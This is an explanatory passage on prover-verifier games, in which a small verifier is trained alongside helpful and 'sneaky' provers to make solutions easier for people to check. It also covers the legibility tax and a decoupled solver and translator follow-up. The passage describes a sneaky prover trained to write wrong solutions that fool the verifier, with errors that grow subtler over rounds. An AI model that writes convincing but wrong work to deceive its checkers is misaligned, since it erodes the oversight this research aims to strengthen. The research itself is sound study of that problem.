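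An ideal verifier would accept every right solution from the helpful prover (*completeness*) and reject every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write (*soundness*). The researchers could only test whether the verifier got closer to both.

The prover's reward depends on how far the verifier's score lies above or below the average for solutions to the same problem. For a difference of 0.6, the rewards are:

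| Solution | Helpful role | Sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 0.6 above average | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Wrong, 0.6 above average | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Right or wrong, below average | −1 | −1 |

Under the rule in the last row, a correct solution that the verifier rates unconvincing gets a lower reward than a wrong one it rates convincing. Kirchner and colleagues put persuasion ahead of correctness because training went worse when they put correctness first.

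Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover got more problems right. Contractors also judged the prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they found its solutions as easy to judge as those of the model before training, which had solved far fewer problems. Training with a small verifier can thus teach a model to write solutions that are easier for people to judge. Verifiers with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked, but one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read.

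Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the game's sneaky prover could also help train critics by planting errors for them to find. Its errors became subtler with each round, and contractors found them harder to spot, although they warn that this test had design flaws. In other work, automatically planted errors have been repetitive, but training a prover to deceive an improving verifier gives it a stronger incentive to vary its errors.

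Making solutions readable lowered accuracy, a loss the researchers call a *legibility tax*. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the test problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only on results.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. The solver trains only to get the right result. The translator rewrites each solution in a form that a small verifier can check, and loses reward if it changes the result. In a test on school mathematics, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. A single model that Kim and Lee trained with a method similar to the original game was right only 22.3% of the time. They note that this model had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which may account for much of the difference. They did not test whether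 people found the translated solutions easier to judge.

The translator's explanation may not resemble how the solver found the result. This does no harm for a mathematical solution, because the argument's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it, and a critic can check it without seeing the trace. The same training would not help a critic verify an agent's claim that it ran its tests and they all passed, because the critic would still need the log, no matter how clearly the agent wrote the claim.
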